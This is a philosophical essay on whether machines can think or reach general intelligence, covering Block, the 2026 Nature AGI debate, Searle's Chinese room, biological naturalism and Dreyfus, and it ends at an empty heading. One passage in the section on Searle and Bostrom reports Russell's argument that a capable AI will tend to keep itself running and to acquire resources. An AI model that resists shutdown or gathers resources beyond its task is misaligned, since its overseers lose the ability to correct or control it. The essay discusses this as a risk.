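In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. He was worried by ELIZA, a program written by Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA looks for key words in whatever the user types and ranks them, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" brings up one of its stock replies about fathers. It also turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you" so that it can return a remark as a question. Weizenbaum found that his secretary wanted him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block noted that judges can also be too strict, and reject an intelligent machine because its style is a little mechanical.

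He therefore improved the behaviourist definition before attacking it. He removed the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could say what makes a series of replies sensible without already using the idea of intelligence. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those that nobody makes. Defining it as a capacity allows for an intelligent being that is paralysed or prefers not to show its intelligence.

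This version is harder to refute than behaviourism about pain. A perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain and feel nothing. It is much less clear how an unintelligent system could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation, since pretending that well would surely require intelligence.

Block's answer was a machine that looks up all its replies. Its programmers go through every possible typed conversation of some fixed length and store those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until time runs out. All its replies are sensible because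 the programmers made sure of that beforehand, but the machine makes no inferences, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. Beings that think differently from us can still be intelligent on this view. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He ruled out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up replies that someone else has already worked out.

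#### The size of the table

The machine would need an absurd amount of storage. Take a conversation of 500 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 choices for each of the 500 places, which gives

20,000⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²¹⁵⁰

possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the programmers would throw away. But if only one string in every 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made a sensible conversation, they would still have to store about 10¹¹⁵⁰. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, works through a smaller case with conversations of 100 words and a vocabulary of 10,000. That already gives 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

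Defenders of the behavioural view reply that no real system could work like this. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, accepts this but calls it irrelevant. He argues that once we see that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how big it would have to be is an open question. He is right if behaviourism is meant as a definition of intelligence, because a definition has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

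The reply works much better as a defence of behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Two people could in principle have the same fingerprints, but a matching print is still good evidence of who was in the room. Likewise, if every known way of conversing well without intelligence would need a machine too big to fit in the universe, a machine that converses well probably works some other way. Maudlin thinks language models are a counterexample, because they are unintelligent systems of manageable size with generally good outputs. But the two sides disagree about whether language models are intelligent, so he needs a separate argument that they are not.

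Choi thinks the size of the table limits how any machine that could really exist can work. People can ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list every product, so a finite system that always answers correctly must contain a method of multiplying. Choi distinguishes memorising, where a system has to grow to cover more cases, from knowing, where a fixed mechanism covers more and more cases. Not everyone will accept this definition of knowing, because it implies that an electronic circuit that correctly adds any two numbers of up to 32 digits does not know addition, since longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. The more modest conclusion that a good conversationalist of realistic size must generalise does not depend on the definition, but it leaves open which methods the system uses and how closely they resemble ours.

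Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's diagnosis. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it is not intelligent. That behaviour differs from an intelligent speaker's in at least one way, since replies that the programmers fixed years ago cannot refer to anything that happened this morning. A defender of Block could say that a prisoner without newspapers is no less intelligent for not knowing the news.

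Block's example does not show a limit on what machines can do, since it depends on the machine conversing perfectly. It also does not undermine functionalism in general, because a functionalist can say that a table of stored replies lacks the network of interacting states that makes up a mind.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 four researchers argued in the journal *Nature* that the machines Turing had imagined were now here. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. (Their co-author Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

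1. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. Current language models do as well as, or better than, many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent.
3. It would be unfair to ask more of a machine than of a person.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

Philosophers call inferring intelligence from behaviour an inference to the best explanation. Nobody sees another person's intelligence directly, but it explains their behaviour better than anything else does. The inference therefore does not depend on a behaviourist definition of intelligence, and Block's imaginary machine does not refute it.

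Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think that the best models meet the first two requirements, and that the third is irrelevant because hardly any humans meet it. They cite GPT-4.5's 73% result in a Turing test, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scientific hypotheses that language models generated and experimenters later confirmed.

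They spend much of their article answering objections. They answer the complaint that language models make things up by noting that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. They answer the complaint that models need far more examples than a child does by arguing that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who takes one. They accept that models do not set their own goals, but compare models to the Oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. They think that critics who move on to a new requirement after each success no longer offer a testable hypothesis.

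Errors do not disqualify a machine if people make just as many. But a commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, a further ability that a machine may or may not have. The chess comparison works for chess because only the final standard of play matters there. But learning an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, as people can, is itself a cognitive task, so a system that could not do it would fall short of the definition.

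The philosopher Daniel Story found a related problem with how the *Nature* article treats bodies. Its authors define AGI by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to expect a machine to have the human abilities that involve movement. They could answer that these are not cognitive tasks, but they would have to say so and explain how they distinguish cognitive tasks from others. Readers could also accept every achievement on the list and still doubt the conclusion, because an olympiad medal shows high ability in one subject but does not establish the breadth that "almost all" implies.

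*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the argument to functionalism. The argument is closer to the behavioural view, however, since a functionalist would also want to know how the system's internal states affect one another.

### Is the performance good enough?

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Marcus also published a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three take their standard from earlier writers on AGI, particularly Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, they argue, success on known tests is weak evidence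 of intelligence, because developers can train systems for those tests and the systems may then do badly on slightly different problems.

They also argue from psychology that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment that Quattrociocchi helped conduct, humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a firm verdict even if the material included a warning that it was uncertain.

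Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus present this as a reason to look past behaviour. But holding back is itself behaviour, and the experimenters found the difference by comparing what people and models did in hard cases. Further tests on pigeons would likewise show what they cannot do with the concept of a person. These examples are good reasons to distrust a narrow set of behavioural tests and to run a wider set.

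Most of the other evidence in the reply is also about performance. Marcus and his co-authors report that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning, depend on people to set up and correct their work, and solve open mathematical problems mainly by searching and recombining known techniques. If these weaknesses are real, they bear directly on whether AI matches human ability. But these claims describe the systems of early 2026, and have to be tested again on each new generation of models before anyone repeats them. The reply also cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This evidence is less direct, because firms may be slow to use a capable system for reasons of cost, law or habit. A low figure would therefore not show that the system fails at the tasks.

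The legal philosopher Brian Leiter proposed a more specific limit in the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter's explanation is that judges are sometimes moved by politics or social policy but leave this out of their written opinions, so a system that learns from the opinions is not exposed to the real reasons. One reader replied that this would be ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Another replied that developers now train models in many ways besides imitating text. Leiter's claim is still unusually useful because he identifies a task at which models should fail and explains why the failure should last.

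### A system's origin as evidence

Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but objects that a good inference has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. Most shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If they learned that a company had spent years making things that look like apples, and that some of these might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, a person's answer is better evidence of intelligence if we know they did not look it up on a phone. Maudlin would more readily accept that an alien made of silicon was intelligent than that a present-day computer was, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

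The rule for updating odds shows how much force this has:

odds of intelligence after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the behaviour if intelligent ÷ chance of the behaviour if not)

Suppose a student who understands the subject is certain to write a perfect exam paper, and one who doesn't would write one once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect paper then raises the odds that the student understands by a factor of 1,000. If the student saw the answers beforehand and had a nine in ten chance of a perfect paper even without understanding, a perfect paper raises those odds by a factor of only about 1.1. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so fluent, humanlike answers from them are much less surprising even if they have no intelligence.

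The remedy is to ask questions whose answers the student cannot have seen. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so copying is a much less plausible explanation for success there than for a pleasant chat. Maudlin's principle therefore weakens some of the evidence that Chen and colleagues collect but leaves other parts fairly strong. Maudlin himself goes further. When another reader asked whether good enough results from a system unlike us could ever persuade him that it was intelligent, he replied that output alone could not.

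*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, makes a similar argument from how language models work. We have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for what people do, but engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without appeal to intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

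A mechanical explanation of behaviour does not rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people say in terms of nerve cells, few people would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. A full account of a mechanism might also explain how the intelligence works. Knowing how engineers trained a network, moreover, does not explain how it arrives at a particular answer.

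### Which disputes are about minds

Part of the difficulty is that "intelligent" is used in different senses. Block used it to mean something like having thought or reason, so his conclusion about the look-up machine is about its mind. Chen and his co-authors begin with a definition based on performance, but they also write of intelligence as something for which behaviour is evidence. Belkin, in Johnson's account, says there are more kinds of minds than people had thought. If AGI is simply the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks, no inference to a hidden cause is needed once a machine can do them. If it is something more, the machine's achievements are only evidence for it, and Maudlin is entitled to ask what else might explain them.

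| Dispute | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine pass for human in a typed conversation? | Performance | Longer games, with expert interrogators who have something to gain |
| Do language models cope with unfamiliar tasks and know when to hold back? | Performance | Tests on new problems that also score the system's confidence |
| Is a perfect look-up machine intelligent? | Mind | An account of which inner processes count as thought |
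| Does a language model's origin weaken the evidence from its behaviour? | Mind | Finding out how much of the behaviour copying could produce |

Even if Maudlin is right about everything, a language model could still do an accountant's work. An imitation apple is useless to someone who wants to eat it, but a tax return prepared by a system without a mind can still be correct. Objections like those of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus matter more to a forecast about what AI will do, because if they are right, the systems cannot yet do some work reliably.

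The argument about agency includes some claims that behaviour can test and some that it cannot. A contributor to Leiter Reports argued that general intelligence needs goals of its own, because in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task and the system has to decide what is worth doing. Behaviour can test whether a machine is able to do this without instructions. Another contributor replied that researchers have already built experimental agents that develop their own goals, and that companies don't want this in the models they release because unpredictable goals would be a serious safety risk. The first contributor also required the goals to belong to the system and not to its makers, which no amount of initiative would prove. People did not choose the evolution and upbringing that gave them their goals, so anyone who thinks a trained machine's goals can only be borrowed has to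 explain why human goals are not borrowed too.

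## The Chinese room and the limits of programs

Block's look-up machine converses perfectly by a method that hardly anyone would call thinking, but a functionalist can reply that a better program would do more than look things up. Searle designed his Chinese room argument to apply to every program, however good. The argument concerns intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief is about its subject.

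### Inside the room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote the program that Searle discussed, which answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this is never stated. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Searle asked what it would be like to carry out such a program by hand.

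Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols across the batches by shape and to choose which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To a reader outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he knows that the English ones are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

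A computer running the program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands no Chinese either. In his view, it lacks even the partial understanding he has of German. Better rules wouldn't help, he argues, because a person could also follow them without understanding Chinese.

Others had told similar stories. Early in the eighteenth century Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging the brain to the size of a mill and could not see how its moving parts would produce perception. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, a stadium full of people act as the switches and memory cells of a computer and translate a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows.

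### The argument in axioms

A later version, Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), sets out the argument as a short proof:

1. Computer programs are syntactic: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have semantic contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

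Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third step. He adds that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He compares this to saying that an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The comparison does not specify how the engine has to work, and Searle leaves open whether silicon could do what neurons do.

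In a companion article, *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese but object that the third step nearly restates the conclusion. They compare the argument to a hypothetical objection to James Clerk Maxwell's proposal, made in the 1860s, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have argued that a man waving a magnet in a dark room makes electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so such waves can't be enough for light. The critic would have been wrong, because the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible waves. The Churchlands think the Chinese room is equally poor evidence about meaning, since people understand meaning no better than Maxwell's contemporaries understood light.

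Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols, purely as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program. He added that symbols have no fixed meaning. The man in the room could decide that they stand for chess moves, while someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions. Some AI researchers doubt that symbols are so flexible. Nobody could turn a page of a Chinese novel into a stock-market forecast by giving each character a new meaning, because the characters recur in patterns that a forecast would not fit. Code-breakers use such patterns to rule out wrong readings. But even if a text makes sense in only one way, it need not mean anything to the machine that prints it.

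The more serious difficulty for Searle is that he offers only two ways to think about a running program. It is either an abstract pattern, which has no effects, or a particular piece of hardware, whose physical details are supposed not to matter. Functionalists think of it as the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. State B of the vending machine causes tea to come out when someone puts in £1, whatever the machine is built of. Searle's third step is therefore not the logical truth he took it to be, at least when applied to running programs, though this doesn't prove that the right causal pattern is enough for meaning.

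Searle also extended the argument to neural networks, replacing the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of a unit or a connection in a network. Nobody in the gym knows Chinese, and one person could do all their calculations in sequence. The Churchlands had suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of its members has. Searle accepted the possibility but said it would have nothing to do with computation.

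### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the paper and the stock of symbols. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does.

Searle imagines the man memorising everything and doing the calculations in his head. The man now contains the whole system but still understands no Chinese, so Searle argues that nothing in the system understands it either. But what is true of a person need not be true of every process the person carries out. A laptop can run a program that imitates an older computer, and the imitated computer can crash while the laptop keeps working. Similarly, the process the man carries out might understand Chinese even though he does not.

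Searle considered a version of this answer with two subsystems in one man, one for English and one for Chinese. He argued that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. If taking something in, transforming it and putting something out were enough for understanding, he thought, his stomach would understand things.

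Each side can fairly accuse the other of assuming what it needs to prove. Searle has not shown that the system understands nothing, and the systems reply would not persuade anyone who isn't already a functionalist that it does understand. The picture of a man with a rule book also hides how much work he has to do. If the rules were those of a language model with 100 billion connection strengths, he would have to do roughly one multiplication per connection for each piece of text. At one multiplication a second, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce the first word of an answer. Searle holds that speed is irrelevant, and perhaps it is, but people who judge what such a system could or couldn't understand are guessing about something they can't really picture.

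### The robot and brain-simulator replies

The robot reply suggests that the program understands nothing because it is cut off from the world. On this view, a computer that controlled a body, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, would understand what its symbols were about. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before.

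He also notes that the reply concedes that strong AI, as he defined it, is false, because if a program needs the right connections to the outside world, then running it is not enough for a mind. He is right, but this does little to weaken his opponents' position, since few engineers care whether a robot's understanding comes from its program alone or from the program together with its sensors. The problem of grounding is whether such connections can give words their meaning, and it also arises for language models.

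In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. The argument is that anyone who denies that the program understands must also deny that she does. Searle finds this an odd proposal from a believer in strong AI, since the theory's appeal was that nobody would need to study the brain to explain the mind. He then replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Searle says the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

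Searle's answer depends on a causal power of the brain that he never describes. He gives the example of the substance angiotensin II, which causes some kinds of thirst by acting on the hypothalamus, but he doesn't say what makes this process a feeling and not just a chemical reaction. Gradual neuron replacement is also a problem for his answer. An artificial neuron that works inside a living brain affects its neighbours just as the old one did, so it has at least some of the brain's causal powers. Searle has to explain which powers it lacks and when understanding would disappear during the replacement.

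### Other minds

The other-minds reply holds that anyone who accepts a person's behaviour as evidence that she understands Chinese has to accept equally good behaviour from a computer as evidence too. Chen and his co-authors later applied the same reasoning to AGI.

Searle replies that his question is what people attribute to someone when they say that she understands, not how they know that she does. If the room shows that the right behaviour can occur without understanding, understanding must be something more than the behaviour.

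The two questions are different, as Searle says, but his position makes the one he sets aside much harder. He thinks Martians might have minds although their brains are made of other stuff, and calls this an empirical matter. But it is hard to see what experiment would settle it, since good behaviour isn't decisive and nobody knows which causal powers count. In practice, Searle says, if a robot behaved like a human in a wide range of situations, he would find it irresistible to suppose that it had a mind, and he would give up the idea only on learning that it ran on a program. A reader who is not already convinced by the Chinese room would have no reason to give up the idea on learning this.

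### Simulation and duplication

Searle thinks people believed in strong AI only because they confused simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire does not burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and a simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza. Searle likewise sees no reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

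The examples of fires, storms and stomachs work because their products are physical. A simulated storm contains descriptions of rain but no water. When the product is information, however, a simulation can produce the real thing. A simulated calculator that adds 17 and 25 gives 42, which is the actual sum. A program that simulates a chess player chooses real chess moves, and a simulated mathematician can produce a proof that is as valid as any other.

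Searle knew this reply and thought it relied on an ambiguity in the word "information". A person who works out that two plus two is four knows what the numeral 4 stands for, while a computer that prints the numeral doesn't know that it stands for anything. In a weaker sense a computer does process information, but so do thermostats and hurricanes, because an observer can describe them as taking something in and putting something out. Searle concluded that the computer has no special likeness to the mind in either sense.

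Thinking is more like addition than rain if people want correct answers from it, and Searle does not claim otherwise. His comparison with rain might hold if they want an inner grasp of meaning, but the comparison can't prove this, because it assumes that understanding is a physical product like water, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Biology and the abstraction fallacy

Searle's view, which he calls biological naturalism, is that mental states are biological products, like milk or the sugar plants make by photosynthesis, and depend on the physical and chemical processes that cause them. He left it to neuroscience to identify these processes, and recent writers have tried to be more specific.

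The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version of the view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks that phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, depends on being alive. A computer's software can move to another machine unchanged, but a brain's activity continually alters its structure, so what it does is hard to separate from what it is made of. Brains also keep the body alive by predicting and regulating variables such as heartbeat and temperature, and Seth suspects that experience is rooted in this regulation. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present path, though more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. He also warns that people expect consciousness to accompany intelligence mainly because the two go together in humans.

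Ned Block asked in the same year whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. He distinguishes the computational role that a process plays from the biological mechanism that carries it out. A sophisticated AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a very simple animal if the role is what matters, but a worse one if the mechanism is. Block doesn't claim to know which is right, but he thinks most current theories of consciousness overlook the possibility that the mechanism matters.

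The evidence for these views is suggestive but hard to test. Everything that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system and a long evolutionary history, so observation alone can't show which of these matters. These views are also easily mistaken for stronger claims. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by how much each would prove if correct. Some count only against the theory that computation determines consciousness, and are compatible with conscious computers. Others would make conscious computers improbable, and only the strongest would make them impossible.

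Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) defends one of the strongest. Alexander Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, although PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he does not speak for the company. He regards biological naturalism as an empirical theory and wants to show that the rival view makes a logical mistake. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

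1. Physical processes are continuous. A voltage varies smoothly and does not come divided into 0s and 1s.
2. Somebody who already has experiences has to divide the process into a finite set of meaningful states. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker.
3. Computation is therefore a description that depends on a mapmaker, not something that goes on in the machine by itself.
4. So computation cannot be what produces experience, because it presupposes someone who has experiences.

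Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but holds that its consciousness would come from its physical make-up and never from its program.

*Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, praises much of Lerchner's paper but rejects its claim that machine consciousness is impossible, on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner can agree about brains, since his argument doesn't rest on biology. Chalmers's objection to Putnam's rock challenges the argument more directly. As Campero and colleagues explain, Chalmers and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini hold that a system's causal structure or mechanisms determine which computation it performs, whether or not anyone is observing it.

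Engineers, for example, build a computer's memory cell so that its voltage settles near one of two levels and quickly returns there after a small disturbance. The cell would keep doing this even if everyone who knew about it died. People do choose to call one level 1 and to let a row of 1s and 0s stand for a bank balance. Lerchner's second step therefore seems true of what the states mean but doubtful of the states themselves. A functionalist needs only the states and their effects on one another. Lerchner could still insist that such effects never constitute experience, but he would need a further argument.

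### Perfect behaviour without a mind

Someone could accept Searle's whole argument and still expect AGI next year. His thought experiment depends on the man's answers being as good as Searle stipulates, because a machine that answered badly would give nobody a reason to think it understood. Searle also says that a system can have human capacities in some area without any intentionality. Lerchner likewise accepts that AI can simulate what, in his view, it cannot have.

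The Churchlands give a reason to take the stipulation seriously. If some rule-governed function, however complicated, relates what people perceive to what they do, then by the results of Church and Turing a computer with enough memory and time can compute it. The difficulty is finding the function and computing it fast enough. In 1990 they thought that conventional programs would fail at both, and they put their hopes in machines organised more like the brain. They based this on the poor performance of conventional programs at tasks like recognising objects, and the Chinese room argument has no bearing on performance.

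Doubts about machine consciousness could still lead to doubts about performance if some tasks can only be done by a conscious being. MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve, or whether it is only a side effect of something else. If long-range planning, for example, required consciousness and computers could not be conscious, they would fail at it.

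A critic who combines these two claims, however, must also hold that no program could produce the same plans as a conscious planner. If a program could, then either the machine running it would be conscious, and Searle and Lerchner would be wrong, or it would plan without consciousness, and planning wouldn't need consciousness. This third claim is about the limits of computation. Penrose makes a claim of this kind. Searle doesn't, and he could hardly do so without taking back the stipulation on which his Chinese room argument depends.

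A person may also define "intelligence" to include consciousness. By that definition, an unconscious machine that designed better aircraft than any engineer would not be intelligent, although the definition would not affect how well its aircraft flew.

### Searle on superintelligence

Searle did try to draw a practical conclusion in his review of Bostrom's book. The review, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014), also covered a book on the information age by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found his case against both of them persuasive. His argument against Bostrom, in the passages that MIRI quotes, has these steps:

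1. If people fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy them, the malice has to be real.
2. Without consciousness there are no real motives, malicious or otherwise.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill people by themselves are not a real danger.

Even if Searle is right that motives require consciousness, the first step is still mistaken, because the danger Bostrom describes does not depend on malice. In a footnote, Bostrom says he thinks a machine could have true intentionality, whatever Searle believes, but that the matter seems irrelevant to his book. He is concerned with a system that is very good at choosing actions that bring about a certain result. People who dislike calling that result the machine's goal can say instead that the machine reliably steers events towards it.

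Software has already caused harm on a small scale without malice or any other motive in Searle's sense. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the company $440 million. MIRI also imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue can crush them. The person has much more reason to ask how good Deep Blue is at winning than whether it "really" plays chess.

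Russell explains how a capable system could do harm without anyone having programmed it to. If a planner controls many quantities but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes when that improves the score even slightly. A system told to deliver parcels as fast as possible, for example, would have no reason to limit noise or the risk to pedestrians unless someone had included them in its objective. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and to acquire resources, whatever its task, because it cannot complete the task if it is switched off. His argument is about which actions lead to which results, and it does not assume that the system has feelings.

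It is not yet known whether future systems will plan this well or whether their designers can specify better objectives, so the failure of Searle's argument does not show that Bostrom's fears are justified. It shows only that those fears do not depend on machines being conscious. People's hopes for AI do not depend on it either, since a program can find a new antibiotic without being conscious.

Searle could instead make the more modest claim that systems without real motives will be less persistent than people or will give up when their instructions run out. This claim about performance could well be true of particular machines, but experimenters would have to establish it by giving them long and poorly specified jobs. The Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect either result.

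## Bodies, skills and common sense

Searle's thought experiment assumes a machine that gives perfect answers. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, argued that programs built from facts and rules would not perform that well. He thought people cope with everyday life because they have bodily skills and a background of shared practices that no programmer could write down. His argument is about performance, so machines' successes and failures are evidence for or against it.

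The RAND Corporation, an American research institute and an early centre of AI, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964. A year later he gave it a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) that the leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed publishing it, and that it later became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into a book in 1972 and revised the book twice. He criticised what the philosopher John Haugeland named "good old-fashioned AI", programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols.

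### Knowing how

Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a simple example of knowledge that people have but cannot state. Fjelland takes this example from Michael Polanyi, who called such knowledge tacit. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and stays upright by riding a series of shallow curves. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it would not help them ride.

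Dreyfus thought that common sense was mostly know-how of the same kind. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein, but his main argument came from his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire a skill. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as how many pieces each side has. With practice the player starts to notice things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later learns to judge a position by what matters to a plan. A grandmaster simply sees the right move. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the grandmaster was still unconsciously following the beginner's rules.

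Allen Newell and Herbert Simon answered that experts were probably following rules unconsciously, since nobody had another explanation of how they choose their moves. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, gives a reason to take this answer seriously. People are aware of only the surface of their own thinking, and observing it is like trying to work out a conjuring trick from the audience. The grandmaster's experience therefore does not show that no rules are involved, though it does remove one reason for believing in them, which is that the expert once learned by rules.

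The record of AI research also supported Dreyfus. In the late 1960s programs did well in tiny simulated worlds, such as a table of coloured blocks, and Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that most of the problem of AI would be solved within a generation. Then researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, and found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped that listing about ten million facts would be enough. By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

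### Four assumptions

Dreyfus believed that AI researchers stayed optimistic because they took four things for granted:

1. The biological assumption: at some level the brain works with on/off switches, as a digital computer does.
2. The psychological assumption: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
3. The epistemological assumption: people can express everything they know in formal rules.
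4. The ontological assumption: the world consists of separate facts, each of which holds independently of the others and of the situation.

The first is a matter for neuroscience. A nerve cell either sends a pulse or does not, which looks digital. But the mathematician John von Neumann suggested in 1956 that the brain also uses the rate at which pulses arrive. A rate varies continuously, so a brain that relied on rates would be an analogue device. Dreyfus was probably right that the comparison with switches was too simple, but this implies little about what machines can do, because computers can simulate continuous processes too. Dreyfus himself pointed out that a program can simulate a network of nerve cells.

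The psychological assumption is about how people think, and a machine need not work the same way. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching millions of positions, which he could not do. The last two assumptions matter more. If people rely on knowledge that cannot be broken down into facts and rules, a program made only of facts and rules will lack that knowledge.

The bicycle example shows a gap in the argument, because a rule can exist even if people cannot state it. Cyclists do not use Polanyi's formula, but an engineer can, and a robot that steers by it may stay upright. The better reason for doubt is that common sense, unlike balance, is not a self-contained problem. Almost any rule about everyday life has exceptions that depend on the situation, and AI researchers discovered this difficulty independently.

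### The frame problem

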